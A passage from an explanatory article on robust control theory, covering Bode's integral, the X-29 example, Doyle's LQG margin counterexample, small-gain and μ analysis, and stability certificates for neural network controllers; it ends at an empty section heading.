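With no delay, |S| in this loop is below 1 at every frequency, however large k is. Feedback then reduces every error and amplifies none. Bode found that this is an exception. If L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, as it does in nearly all real loops, then

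∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. Each p is the growth rate of an *unstable mode*, a way in which the plant runs away when nothing controls it. A deviation that grows as e^(pt) contributes p. (Unstable modes in the controller count as well.) If there are none, the right side is zero. A delay of any length is also enough to bring the integrator under this law.

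The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces the error and positive where feedback amplifies it, so the law requires reduction at some frequencies to be offset by amplification at others. If a designer cuts errors to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 rad/s, those frequencies contribute ln 0.1 = −2.3 to the integral, and other frequencies have to contribute +2.3. If the loop spreads this +2.3 evenly from 1 to 10 rad/s, |S| will be 1.29 there. If it can only use the range from 1 to 4 rad/s, |S| will be 2.15, which exceeds Seiler's limit.

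In practice, the designer cannot make the excess negligible by spreading it thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. Stein (1989) explains why in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, later published as Stein (2003). The loop would have to respond in a precisely controlled way at very high frequencies, where sensors, computers and moving parts no longer behave as the model predicts. Stein calls the highest frequency at which a designer can rely on the model the *available bandwidth*, and nearly all of the trade has to take place below it. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

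When the plant is unstable, log |S| summed over all frequencies is positive, so feedback must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them. A stick balanced on a hand is an unstable plant. If all its mass is at the top, it falls at a growth rate of p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ is the stick's length. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth, Ω, at about 10 to 15 rad/s. Even if the person spreads the excess amplification evenly over that bandwidth, the peak of |S| is at least e^(πp/Ω). For Ω = 12.5 rad/s, this is 2.2 with a one-metre stick, 4.2 with a 30 cm stick and 12 with a 10 cm stick. The 10 cm stick therefore has a stability margin of at most 1/12, which leaves almost no room for imperfect movements. This is Stein's explanation for why nobody can balance a very short stick.

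### The X-29

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency, which made it violently unstable at lower speeds. The instability's growth rate reached 6 per second, so a small pitching motion would double in 0.12 seconds without control. By Stein's formula, flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long.

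Stein estimated the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and assumed that the aircraft needed good control up to 3 rad/s. In the best case, |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s, stays at its peak M up to 40 rad/s, and is 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

40 ln M − 3 = 6π, so M = e^(21.85/40) ≈ 1.73.

For a stable aircraft, the same calculation would give a peak of 1.08. A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of only 34°, and a more realistic version of the curve reached 35°. The military specification required 45°. To guarantee 45° by this formula, the designers would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what they had.

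Meanwhile, several teams had been looking for a better controller, using the most advanced design software of the time. According to Stein, they only discovered at the last moment that the aircraft was almost too unstable for its hardware. It flew because the authorities relaxed the specification, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident.

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, has since checked this analysis against detailed models of the X-29. The models support the figure of 40 rad/s but not Stein's explanation for it. Stein attributed it mainly to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers, but the first bending modes began at about 70 rad/s. The actual limit came from the actuators that moved the control surfaces, and the control law raised it from about 25 to 40 rad/s by compensating for some of their lag. The available bandwidth therefore depended partly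 on the control law, whereas Stein had said it was purely a property of the hardware. In one model at Mach 0.9, the peak of |S| was also much higher than Stein's minimum, at 2.7, with a phase margin of 35°.

Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft. Estimating the available bandwidth from the hardware made the aircraft look more robust than it did in its detailed models, though the gain and phase margins in those models were still acceptable. Grauer concludes that Stein's calculation is useful for insight but too imprecise for design. The imprecision comes from guessing the bandwidth and the shape of the curve. Bode's integral is exact, and in Grauer's X-29 model it matched the growth rate to every decimal place shown.

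All these margins apply to small signals. A control surface can move only so far and so fast, and Stein points out that any controller with limited authority will lose control of an unstable plant after a large enough disturbance. In his simulations of the X-29, small commands gave a normal response, but slightly larger ones pushed the control surfaces to their maximum speed and the aircraft diverged. Similarly, the Saab JAS-39 crashed on landing in February 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws, but the aircraft had a second accident with similar causes in August 1993.

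### Optimal regulators and what the estimator takes away

The *linear quadratic regulator*, the standard controller from optimal control theory, minimises a running total of squared deviations and squared control effort. It measures every state variable and sets the control to a weighted sum of them. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, give its guaranteed margins when this total has no terms that multiply states by controls. The loop gain can fall to half its design value or rise without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60°.

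Both guarantees hold because, in the optimal loop with a single input, |1 + L| is at least 1 at every frequency, so L is always at least 1 away from −1. If the true gain is m times the expected gain, a steady oscillation requires mL = −1, or L = −1/m. For every m above one half, −1/m is less than 1 away from −1, so L cannot equal it. The phase margin is the angle at 0 between L and −1 when |L| = 1. The points 0, −1 and L then form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third side at least as long, so this angle is at least 60°.

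The same property means that |S| never exceeds 1. This is consistent with Bode's integral because the regulator's loop gain falls off only as 1/ω, like that of the integrator without delay. Real sensors and actuators add lag, so no real loop has quite this guarantee.

The problem is harder when the controller cannot measure every state. The usual remedy is a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the states by predicting them from a model and correcting the prediction with each measurement. Combining the filter with the controller gives a *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

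Doyle's proof is a plant with two states, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

The control is u, w is a random disturbance, and the only measurement is x₁ plus noise. The true input gain is m, but the estimator's model has m = 1. The objective to minimize is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the optimal control is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The estimator corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the measured and the predicted x₁, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise. Setting q = σ = 60 gives f = d = 10.

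Two plant states and two estimates make a fourth-order system, and the roots of this polynomial are the growth rates of its modes:

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m).

The loop can be stable only if every coefficient is positive. The last coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)fd, which is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(fd), or 1.01 here. An input gain 1 percent higher than the model's puts the loop at the edge of stability, and any higher gain makes it unstable. The full stability test also gives a lower limit on m of about 0.93. If both states were measured, the same regulator would be stable for any m above 0.2.

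The sensitivity function shows the same problem. For constant signals, L is −100/101 in this loop, so S is 101, and feedback makes a constant error about a hundred times larger. Past the limit, the loop fails slowly. At m = 1.02, if time is in seconds, a deviation doubles about every 16 seconds.

Penalising deviations more heavily or assuming stronger disturbances raises f or d, and so further reduces the margin 1/(fd). Doyle remarks that control engineers had often treated both steps as ways to make a design less sensitive.

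Engineers now widely use optimal controllers with estimators, and margins as small as Doyle's seldom appear in accounts of that work. Doyle's plant only partly supports the common reply that sensible design weights avoid the problem. As long as w enters both states equally, no choice of q and σ helps, because f and d are always above 4 and the upper limit on m stays below 1.0625. The designer has to change the description of the disturbance. If the filter's model has w entering only where the control does, with the same q and σ, the loop is stable for m between about 0.70 and 1.13. If the model also makes that disturbance far stronger than the real one, with σ at a million, the range becomes roughly 0.27 to 3.1. Doyle had suggested fictitious noise of this kind as a promising remedy. The filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise, and it reacts more strongly to measurement errors.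 Good margins are therefore possible for this plant, but the optimisation does not produce them by itself, so the designer has to check.

Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the regulator's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" for this reason. The problem carries over to learned controllers. Seiler describes reinforcement learning experiments on Doyle's example, where a policy that learns from unlimited data converges to the optimal LQG controller and is just as fragile. Adding more random disturbance during training made the margins smaller, as the formula for d would suggest. Multiplying the control signal by a randomly varying factor close to 1 during training restored robustness by making the policy learn with slightly wrong input gains.

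## Describing the errors a system must withstand

Most models have several errors at once. Some are wrong numbers, and others are behavior missing from the model, such as a vibration the designer left out or a throttle that stops responding once it is fully open. The uncertainty set has to cover all of them.

Peet's *Modeling Uncertainty and Robustness* calls external disturbances the "most benign source of uncertainty". A bounded disturbance, such as a gust of wind, cannot make a stable linear loop unstable, but an error in the model can.

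An uncertainty set specifies what is possible but not how likely it is. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, defends this choice with the example of a drone. It may be more practical to promise that the drone will not crash while gusts stay below 35 mph than to work out a detailed probability distribution for the wind. The drawback, as Tedrake admits, is that worst-case guarantees are often pessimistic about how the system will really perform. (Designers can also use a set of probability distributions, an approach that recurs in policy training.)

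### Ranges, frequency bounds and sectors

The simplest uncertainty set gives each unknown parameter a range. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) has an example in which the plant vibrates at about 13 rad/s and the vibration dies away slowly. The designer knows the frequency ωₙ and the damping ratio ζ to within 20 percent:

ωₙ = 13(1 + 0.2δ₁) and ζ = 0.01(1 + 0.2δ₂), with δ₁ and δ₂ between −1 and 1.

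Writing the errors as δ₁ and δ₂ puts quantities with different units on one scale.

NASA compared two controllers for this plant. One cuts its gain at high frequencies, so it hardly excites the vibration. The other is twice as fast and relies on a notch filter, which blocks signals close to 13 rad/s. The notch controller has the larger phase margin, 65° against 55°, and a respectable gain margin of 2.3. But the notch has to be at the right frequency. An error of only 3.7 percent in the parameters is enough to make the loop unstable, while the slower controller tolerates errors of 63 percent.

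Ranges are no use for dynamics that the designer left out, because the model has no parameter for them. Engineers instead bound the relative error at each frequency, writing

true plant = P(1 + WΔ).

Here P is the nominal model, W(ω) is the largest relative error at frequency ω, and Δ is any stable linear system whose gain never exceeds 1. In an example from NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), the model is accurate to within 10 percent for slow signals. Above 2 rad/s, the error bound grows, reaching 100 percent at about 20 rad/s. Beyond that frequency, the designer does not know whether the plant will respond in the right direction.

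Engineers often describe a nonlinear component by bounding its graph. A throttle that follows its command up to a limit and then stays there always has an output between zero and the command. Its graph therefore lies in the *sector* between the lines of slope 0 and slope 1. A proof that uses only the sector holds for every curve that fits in it.

### Pulling out the unknown part

The designer next rearranges the loop into two blocks connected in feedback. Block M contains everything the designer knows, including the controller, and block Δ contains everything unknown. *A Whirlwind Tour of Robust Control*, lecture notes by Matni and Hsu, shows that errors added to the plant, errors that multiply it and errors in the coefficients of its equations all fit this form. When there are several unknowns, Δ is a matrix with one in each diagonal block and zeros elsewhere.

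A relative error in the plant acts like an extra signal q at the plant's input. This signal passes through the plant, the sensor and the controller, and comes back as −Tq, where T is the complementary sensitivity function. The known block is therefore M = −WT.

The *small-gain theorem* states that the loop of M and Δ is stable if each is stable and the product of their gains is below 1. Suppose the product is g. A signal that goes once around the loop comes back at most g times as large, after two trips at most g² times, and so on. All the trips together add up to at most

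1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

times the original signal, which is finite. The argument uses nothing about Δ except its gain.

If Δ can be any stable linear system below a given gain, the condition is also necessary. NASA's proof starts from a frequency at which |M| is too large. It then constructs a permitted Δ, such as a gain combined with a delay, so that a sine wave of that frequency travels around the loop and returns with the same size and phase, and the loop oscillates forever. Engineers can put this Δ into a detailed simulation to see what the failure would look like.

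NASA tested a controller with a bandwidth of 6 rad/s against the error bound that reaches 100 percent at 20 rad/s. The peak of |WT| was 0.3, so the loop could withstand errors 3.3 times as large as the bound allows. A faster controller, at 30 rad/s, still had a phase margin of 76°, but its peak was 1.4, so an error 70 percent as large as the bound allows would make it oscillate at 199 rad/s.

### Worst-case gain and H-infinity design

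The gain in the small-gain theorem is the *H-infinity norm*, written ‖M‖∞. For a system with one input and one output, it is the peak of |M| over all frequencies, so the peak of |S| that limits a loop's margins is the H-infinity norm of S. With several inputs, the gain also depends on how the signal is divided among them, and the norm uses the division that gives the largest gain. Tedrake equivalently defines the norm as the square root of the largest possible ratio of output energy to input energy, where a signal's energy is the total of its squared values over time.

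H-infinity design looks for the controller that minimises this norm for a chosen pair of signals, usually from the disturbances to the errors and control effort that the designer wants to keep small. Tedrake presents it as a game. An opponent chooses the disturbance w to maximise the total over time of

x² + u² − γ²w²,

where x is the error and u is the control, and the controller tries to keep the total down. If the controller can hold it to zero or less when the system starts at rest, the gain from w to x and u together is at most γ. The designer lowers γ until no controller can do this.

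A car whose speed error follows dx/dt = u + w shows how H-infinity design differs from optimal control. With u = −kx, the worst disturbance is constant, and the gain is √(1 + 1/k²). The linear quadratic regulator for the cost x² + u² has k = 1, which gives a gain of 1.41. Raising k to 5 reduces the gain to 1.02, and the gain keeps falling as k increases, so H-infinity design would raise k without limit. With k that high, even a slight delay in the speed readings makes the car unstable.

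The design fails because its problem statement left out the delay. To include an error Δ, the designer adds the signals that enter and leave Δ to those whose gain the design minimises. Matni and Hsu connect this to the small-gain theorem, by which the loop is stable for every Δ with a gain up to γ if the controller keeps the gain from Δ's output back to its input below 1/γ. Minimising that gain therefore maximises the largest error the loop is certain to withstand.

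### The delayed integrator again

The integrator with gain k and delay τ is a good test of the small-gain theorem because its exact limit is known to be kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. Take the loop without delay as the nominal model and treat the delay as an error. At frequency ω, the relative error is e^(−iωτ) − 1. Its size is 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which is never more than ωτ. The nominal loop has |T| = k/√(ω² + k²), so

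ωτ|T| = kτ × ω/√(ω² + k²) < kτ.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the loop is stable for any kτ below 1. With k = 5, this covers delays below 0.2 seconds, but the loop is stable for delays below 0.314 seconds, so a loop with a 0.25-second delay fails the test even though it is stable.

This gap between what a test certifies and what is true is called *conservatism*. Here it comes from the set, which includes plants that are not delays; the theorem is exact for that set. In one of these plants, the car's speed is the accumulated sum of the corrections minus 0.9τ times the present correction, so each correction first pushes the speed in the wrong direction. The relative error of this plant is 0.9ωτ, which is within the bound, and the loop is unstable once kτ exceeds 1/0.9, or 1.11. Replacing 0.9 with numbers closer to 1 brings the limit on kτ down towards 1.

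A tighter set excludes such plants. The relative error from a delay never exceeds 2, while ωτ grows without limit. With a bound of 2 sin(ωτ/2) up to ωτ = π, and 2 beyond that, the theorem certifies the loop up to kτ = 1.48. A gap remains because the set still allows errors of any phase within the bound, while a real delay has a definite phase at each frequency.

The looser test, which uses the small-gain argument to require kτ below 1, has the advantage of also covering a delay that varies over time, as long as it never exceeds τ. The exact limit of π/2 assumes a constant delay. The rejected loop with the 0.25-second delay was barely usable anyway, so the designer loses little by being cautious in this example.

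### Errors in several places at once

An engineer might try to avoid these complications by varying one component at a time and checking that the loop stays stable. This can be badly misleading when the errors interact. NASA's small-gain lecture includes a simplified spinning satellite, which Doyle first analysed in 1978. It has two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the real gains of its input channels are 1 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂ times what the model predicts. Working out the growth rates shows that the loop is stable exactly when

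2 + ε₁ + ε₂ > 0 and 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 101ε₁ε₂ > 0.

If ε₂ is zero, both conditions hold for every ε₁ above −1. The gain of either channel can therefore rise without limit, or fall almost to zero, as long as the other is exactly right. But if one gain is 10 percent too high and the other 10 percent too low, the longer expression equals 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, and the satellite becomes unstable. The instability comes from the term 101ε₁ε₂, which is zero whenever either error is zero. For this reason, NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) warns that margins for one loop at a time can be "overly optimistic".

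The size of error a system can withstand can also depend on whether errors may carry signals from one channel to another. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives the example of a two-channel system whose steady-state response is a matrix T, with eigenvalues of ½ and a largest singular value of about 250. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies an input whose direction it leaves unchanged, and the largest singular value is the most it can multiply the size of any input. If the error multiplies both channels by the same number, the system can withstand errors up to 1/½ = 2. If the error can be any matrix, the system can withstand errors only up to about 1/250 = 0.004.

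One matrix with these properties has rows (½, 250) and (0, ½). A signal in channel 2 produces a signal 250 times as large in channel 1, but nothing returns from channel 1 to channel 2. A coupling error of 0.004 from channel 1 to channel 2, with the appropriate sign, completes a loop with a gain of 1. Errors within each channel cannot complete this loop, so they are harmless up to a size of 2, even if they are independent.

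NASA's lecture on structured examples describes a dynamic plant of the same kind, in which the second input affects the first output ten times as strongly as it affects the second. Each channel alone has an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of 90°. Varying both channels together hardly changes this result, but a coupling error of 0.196 makes the loop unstable. The calculation cannot show whether such a coupling could occur in the real machine, and NASA leaves that judgement to the engineer.

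### The structured singular value

Doyle's *structured singular value*, μ, gives the tolerance for whatever form of error the engineer considers possible. Matni and Queen (2019), in *A Whirlwind Tour of Robust Control 2*, define it as

μ(M) = 1/(size of the smallest permitted Δ for which I − MΔ is singular).

A matrix is *singular* if it has no inverse, and the loop is at the edge of instability when I − MΔ is singular. A larger μ means a smaller tolerance. In Recht's example, μ is ½ if the same error affects both channels and about 250 if any coupling is possible. Other structures give values in between. For a system whose response varies with frequency, the engineer calculates μ at each frequency, and the largest value determines the tolerance. The small-gain test is the special case in which Δ has no known structure.

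The same calculation can show whether performance stays acceptable across the uncertainty set. Keeping the gain from disturbances to errors below a limit is equivalent to keeping the system stable when an extra, fictitious Δ connects the errors back to the disturbances. In one of NASA's examples with two inputs and two outputs, the largest gain from the reference to the error is 1.13 in the nominal model. It reaches 2.16 for some model in the uncertainty set, although the loop would stay stable with model errors more than twice as large as those assumed.

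Calculating μ exactly is *NP-hard* in general. No known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. When the unknowns are real parameters, even approximating μ to within a guaranteed factor is NP-hard. Engineers therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on μ.

The upper bound comes from changing the units of the signals. If Δ affects each channel separately, measuring a channel in different units changes M but leaves Δ the same, because the signals entering and leaving Δ change by the same factor. In the matrix with rows (½, 250) and (0, ½), measuring channel 2 in units 10,000 times smaller reduces the 250 to 0.025 and leaves the diagonal unchanged. The largest singular value falls to about 0.51, which proves that independent errors up to a size of 1.95 are harmless. A computer can search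 efficiently for the best units. *Summary and conclusions* (Lall, 2001) states that the bound is exact if Δ consists of no more than three separate unstructured blocks.

For the lower bound, the computer searches for a specific Δ that makes the loop unstable. The two bounds are often close. For NASA's slower controller in the vibration example, the software proves stability up to 3.170 times the assumed error and finds an unstable case at 3.177 times. Matni and Hsu report a similar result for two carts joined by a spring, with both masses and the spring's stiffness uncertain by 20 percent. The loop tolerates 288 percent of that uncertainty, and an unstable case exists at 289 percent. In that case, both carts are 58 percent lighter and the spring is 58 percent stiffer than in the model. The software also ranks the parameters by their effect on the margin. Widening the range of either mass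 by a quarter reduces the margin by about 12 percent, while the same change to the spring's range reduces it by only 3 percent.

Checking μ at a finite list of frequencies can miss a failure. The software guide *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins* describes a mass on a spring with uncertain damping, which can become unstable only at 1 rad/s. A list of 40 frequencies that leaves out 1 rad/s gives an infinite upper bound on the margin, although the mass oscillates forever once the damping falls to zero.

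Engineers can also design controllers to reduce μ. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) describes a method that alternates between finding the best units for a fixed controller and finding the best H-infinity controller for fixed units. Computers can solve each step, but alternating between them may not produce the best controller overall.

### Integral quadratic constraints

Ranges, frequency bounds and sectors seem to need separate theories, but *integral quadratic constraints* (IQCs) can express all of them. The idea, as Matni and Queen explain it, is to replace an awkward component with an inequality that its input and output always satisfy. If v is the component's input and w its output, the inequality has the form

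∫ [v(ω), w(ω)]\* Π(ω) [v(ω), w(ω)] dω ≥ 0.

Here v(ω) and w(ω) are the parts of the signals at frequency ω, stacked in a column. The star marks the corresponding row of complex conjugates, and Π(ω) is a matrix of weights that may vary with frequency. If the weights are γ² for v and −1 for w, with no cross terms, the inequality requires the component's gain to be at most γ, as in the small-gain theorem. Other weights can express a sector or restrict the phase.

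The proof of stability then combines this inequality with a *certificate*, an energy-like function that decreases as the system runs. Take the system

x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + g(x(t)), where |g(x)| ≤ 0.3|x|,

and use x² as the energy. In one step, the energy changes by (0.6x + g)² − x² = −0.64x² + 1.2xg + g². For a large enough g this would be positive, but the bound on g means that 0.09x² − g² is never negative. Adding three times this quantity to the change gives

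−0.37x² + 1.2xg − 2g²,

which is negative for every x and g unless both are zero. Since the added quantity was at least zero, the actual change must be negative too, and the system is stable.

The answer was obvious in this small case because x shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, but the same procedure works with many variables and several unknown components. A computer searches for the energy function and the multipliers (here, the number 3) together, which is a convex problem it can solve reliably. When several inequalities apply at once, failing to find multipliers does not prove that the system is unstable, so the method can be conservative. Neural network activation functions also satisfy inequalities of this kind.

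An extra inequality can rule out behavior that would make a system unstable. Suppose a car's speed error y follows dy/dt = −kφ(y), where φ describes a throttle that reaches its limit for large errors. If the engineer knows only that φ(y) is never larger than y in size, the set of possible throttles includes φ(y) = −y, which works backwards, so the engineer cannot rule out that the error will grow. The sector bound adds that φ(y) never has the opposite sign to y. Then y² changes at the rate −2kyφ(y), which is never positive, so the error cannot grow at any positive gain k.

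### Learning the bounds from data

All these methods start from figures such as "20 percent", which often come from experience or component data sheets. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, showed how to obtain them from experiments and carry them through to a controller. They assumed a system of the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

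where the matrices A and B are unknown, w is random noise, and the controller can measure the whole state x. Their method, *Coarse-ID control*, fits A and B to the data, estimates how wrong the fit could be, and then designs a controller for every system within that error.

For the theoretical analysis, they start the system from zero N times, apply random inputs and fit the model by least squares to the last step of each run. With n states and p inputs, the error in the estimate of B is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

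16(σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ)/N),

where σ_w is the size of the noise and σ_u that of the inputs. The bound holds once N is at least 8(n + p) + 16 ln(4/δ). Halving the error takes four times as many experiments. The bound for A has the same form but also depends on how easily the inputs and the noise can excite every part of the system, because nobody can learn much about a motion that never occurs in the data.

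The bound is rigorous but very loose. For two states, one input, 95 percent confidence and inputs no larger than the noise, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in B takes about 670,000 experiments. Inputs ten times larger than the noise reduce this to 6,700. Dean and colleagues therefore also suggest the *bootstrap*, which uses all the data from each run. It simulates new data sets from the fitted model, fits a model to each and records how far these estimates differ from the original fit. The 95th percentile of those distances is the error bound. This bound is tighter, but its stated confidence is only approximate, and Dean and colleagues recommend the rigorous bounds for critical systems.

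In the last step, the controller minimises the worst cost over all A and B within the error bounds. Dean and colleagues solve a slightly conservative version of this problem and prove that, with enough data, the resulting controller's cost exceeds the best possible by a fraction that shrinks as 1/√N. In their simulations, a controller that treated the fitted model as exact was frequently unstable, even with abundant data, while the robust method found a stable controller from few observations. The guarantee applies only if the real system has the assumed form. If the system is nonlinear, for example, more data will narrow the error bounds around a linear model that is still wrong.

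It also matters what was controlling the system when the data were collected. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, notes that an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, for its own safety and that of the people around it. Suppose such a controller sets u = Kx. Without noise, the next state is (A + BK)x, and for any matrix E of the right shape,

A + BK = (A − EK) + (B + E)K.

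Because u always equals Kx, the effects of x and u cannot be separated in the data. A plant with the matrices A − EK and B + E would produce exactly the same data as the real one, however much is collected.

Suppose, for instance, that one car with a single state has A = 1 and B = 1, and another has A = 1.5 and B = 2. With K = −0.5, the error halves at each step in both cars. If an engineer reduces the correction to K = −0.2, the error in the first car shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step, while in the second it grows by a factor of 1.1. The engineer can tell from the data that the present loop is stable, but not whether the new one will be.

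Recht concludes that the parameters of closed-loop systems cannot be identified, which is true as long as the controller stays fixed and nothing else changes the input. Adding a small random signal to the input u separates its effect from that of the state, as does collecting data with several different controllers. But the added signal can't be large on a robot that has to stay safe. In Dean and colleagues' formula, the error in B is inversely proportional to the size of the input, which suggests that a signal half as large needs four times as much data for the same accuracy.

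## Proving that a neural network controller stays stable

The designers of a neural network controller know every weight in it, but the resulting formula contains thousands of nested nonlinear functions and is too complicated for the usual stability tests. Control engineers therefore use the method behind integral quadratic constraints, which replaces each nonlinear function with an inequality that it satisfies.

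### An inequality for each neuron

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum v through a fixed curve, the *activation function*. Two common choices are ReLU, which outputs zero for negative v and v itself otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. The slope of both curves is always between 0 and 1. If v changes by δv, the output h therefore changes in the same direction and by no more than v does, which is equivalent to

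δh(δv − δh) ≥ 0.

Both curves also pass through zero, so h(v − h) ≥ 0.

Suppose drag removes a tenth of a car's speed error x each second, and the controller is a single tanh neuron with gain b:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − bh, where h = tanh(x(t)).

With b = 1.2, one step changes x² by −0.19x² − 2.16xh + 1.44h². This could be positive for arbitrary h, but here h(x − h) is never negative. Adding 2.16h(x − h) to the change gives −0.19x² − 0.72h², which is negative whenever x is not zero. The actual change is no larger than this sum, so it is also negative and the error dies out. The same argument works for every b below 1.9, with other multipliers in place of 2.16. The limit is exact because above 1.9 even a tiny error changes sign and grows at each step.

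Here x² is a *Lyapunov function*, which proves stability because it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every path the system can take.

The inequality h(x − h) ≥ 0 also allows h = 0, so a proof that relies on it can succeed only if the loop would be stable with all its neurons switched off. Suppose the error instead grows by a tenth each second without control, and b is 0.6. The correction cannot exceed 0.6, so an error above 6 grows faster than the controller can reduce it, but errors below about 6 still shrink to zero. The set of starting states from which a system returns to its target is its *region of attraction*. In this example, it runs from about −6 to 6.

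An engineer can prove part of this with a tighter inequality that holds only over a limited range. For errors up to 5, tanh(x) is at least a fifth of x, so each step multiplies the error by a factor between 0.5 and 0.98. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, define the robust region of attraction, which contains only the states from which the system returns under every member of the uncertainty set.

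### One matrix inequality for the whole loop

With many states and neurons, a computer has to search for the Lyapunov function and the multipliers. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, set out this search for a linear plant. Their Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of the squares and products of the states, with the weights in a matrix P. Neuron i has input vᵢ, output hᵢ and a multiplier λᵢ that cannot be negative. The loop is stable if, for some ρ below 1,

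V(next state) − ρ²V(x) + 2Σλᵢhᵢ(vᵢ − hᵢ) ≤ 0

for every possible x and h. The sum is never negative for the real network, so V must shrink at each step to ρ² times its previous value or less. With ρ = 0.9, it loses at least 19 percent per step.

The next state and every vᵢ are weighted sums of the states and the neurons' outputs. The left side is therefore a quadratic expression in x and h, and the condition holds if the matrix of its coefficients has no positive eigenvalue. This requirement is called a *linear matrix inequality* because the unknowns, P and the λᵢ, enter it linearly. Finding them is a convex problem as long as the controller's weights and ρ are fixed. If the weights were also unknown, the unknowns would multiply one another and the problem would no longer be convex. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore train the controller first, test the result, and retrain if it fails.

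Biases complicate this because they can move the point where the system comes to rest. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) avoids locating that point by comparing two runs of the same loop. The biases cancel in the difference between the runs, and the inequality in δh and δv still applies. The proof shows that any two runs converge to each other. If one run settles at a point, every run settles there, but Wang and colleagues also construct a loop with a time-varying uncertain component whose runs converge to each other without ever settling.

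To account for disturbances, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use a more general certificate called *dissipativity*. A system is dissipative if some nonnegative *storage function* V rises at each step by no more than a specified supply. If the supply is γ²d² − e², where d is the disturbance and e the error, adding up all the steps from rest shows that the gain from disturbance to error is at most γ. With a supply of zero, V can never rise, as in an ordinary stability proof.

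### Summarising the network in one number

The matrix has a row for every neuron, so the full method soon runs out of memory. A much smaller test uses only the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. This constant is the smallest K for which the network is robust in the sense Chaudhuri and colleagues applied to programs. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if K times the gain of the rest of the loop is below 1.

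Multiplying together the largest magnification of each layer gives an easy upper bound on K. This bound is usually far too high, because the signal one layer magnifies most is rarely the one the next layer magnifies most. The LipSDP method gets a tighter bound from the neurons' slope inequalities, but its matrix is again as large as the network. Newer methods work through the network one layer at a time, so their memory use hardly depends on its depth.

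A single number does not capture the direction of the network's response, so the small-gain test cannot rule out a response in the wrong direction, as in the throttle example. In the example with drag, where K is 1, the test therefore certifies the car only for b below 0.1, although the loop is stable for b up to 1.9.

As a compromise, Wang and colleagues split the large matrix inequality into one part for the plant and one for the network, linked by three matrices that describe how the two interact. A layer-by-layer Lipschitz method handles all but the last layer of the network. The remaining inequalities depend only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, and a solver adjusts the linking matrices in turn. The small-gain test is the special case in which the linking matrices contain only one adjustable number.

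Wang and colleagues tested the method on a model of a 12 kg spacecraft docking with another. The model has four states, two for relative position and two for relative velocity. A linear quadratic regulator does the basic steering, and a network with layers of 256, 256 and 2 tanh neurons adds a correction. The thrust along each axis may differ from the command by up to 5 percent. The researchers then bounded the gain from a thrust disturbance to the position and velocity.

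| Method | Proven bound on the gain |
|---|---|
| Full matrix inequality | 1.15 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 1.23 |
| Small gain, best Lipschitz estimate | 1.79 |
| Small gain, other Lipschitz estimates | 1.96 to 2.10 |

All of these bounds are valid, so the true gain is at most 1.15, and the best small-gain result overstates it by at least 56 percent. The compromise method's bound is within 7 percent of the full method's, but only with the Lipschitz estimate that takes the most computation. With estimates that take less, its bounds range from 1.38 to 1.48.

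The docking network was small enough for the full method. To find where that method fails, Wang and colleagues used a made-up linear plant with five states and networks with 50 neurons per layer. At 60 layers, the full method gave a bound of 7.68, the compromise 7.75 and the best small-gain test 9.20. At 80 layers, or 4,000 neurons, the full method ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 GB. The compromise still worked at 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons, where it gave a bound of 7.72, compared with 10.29 for the best small-gain test.

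### Checking the states box by box

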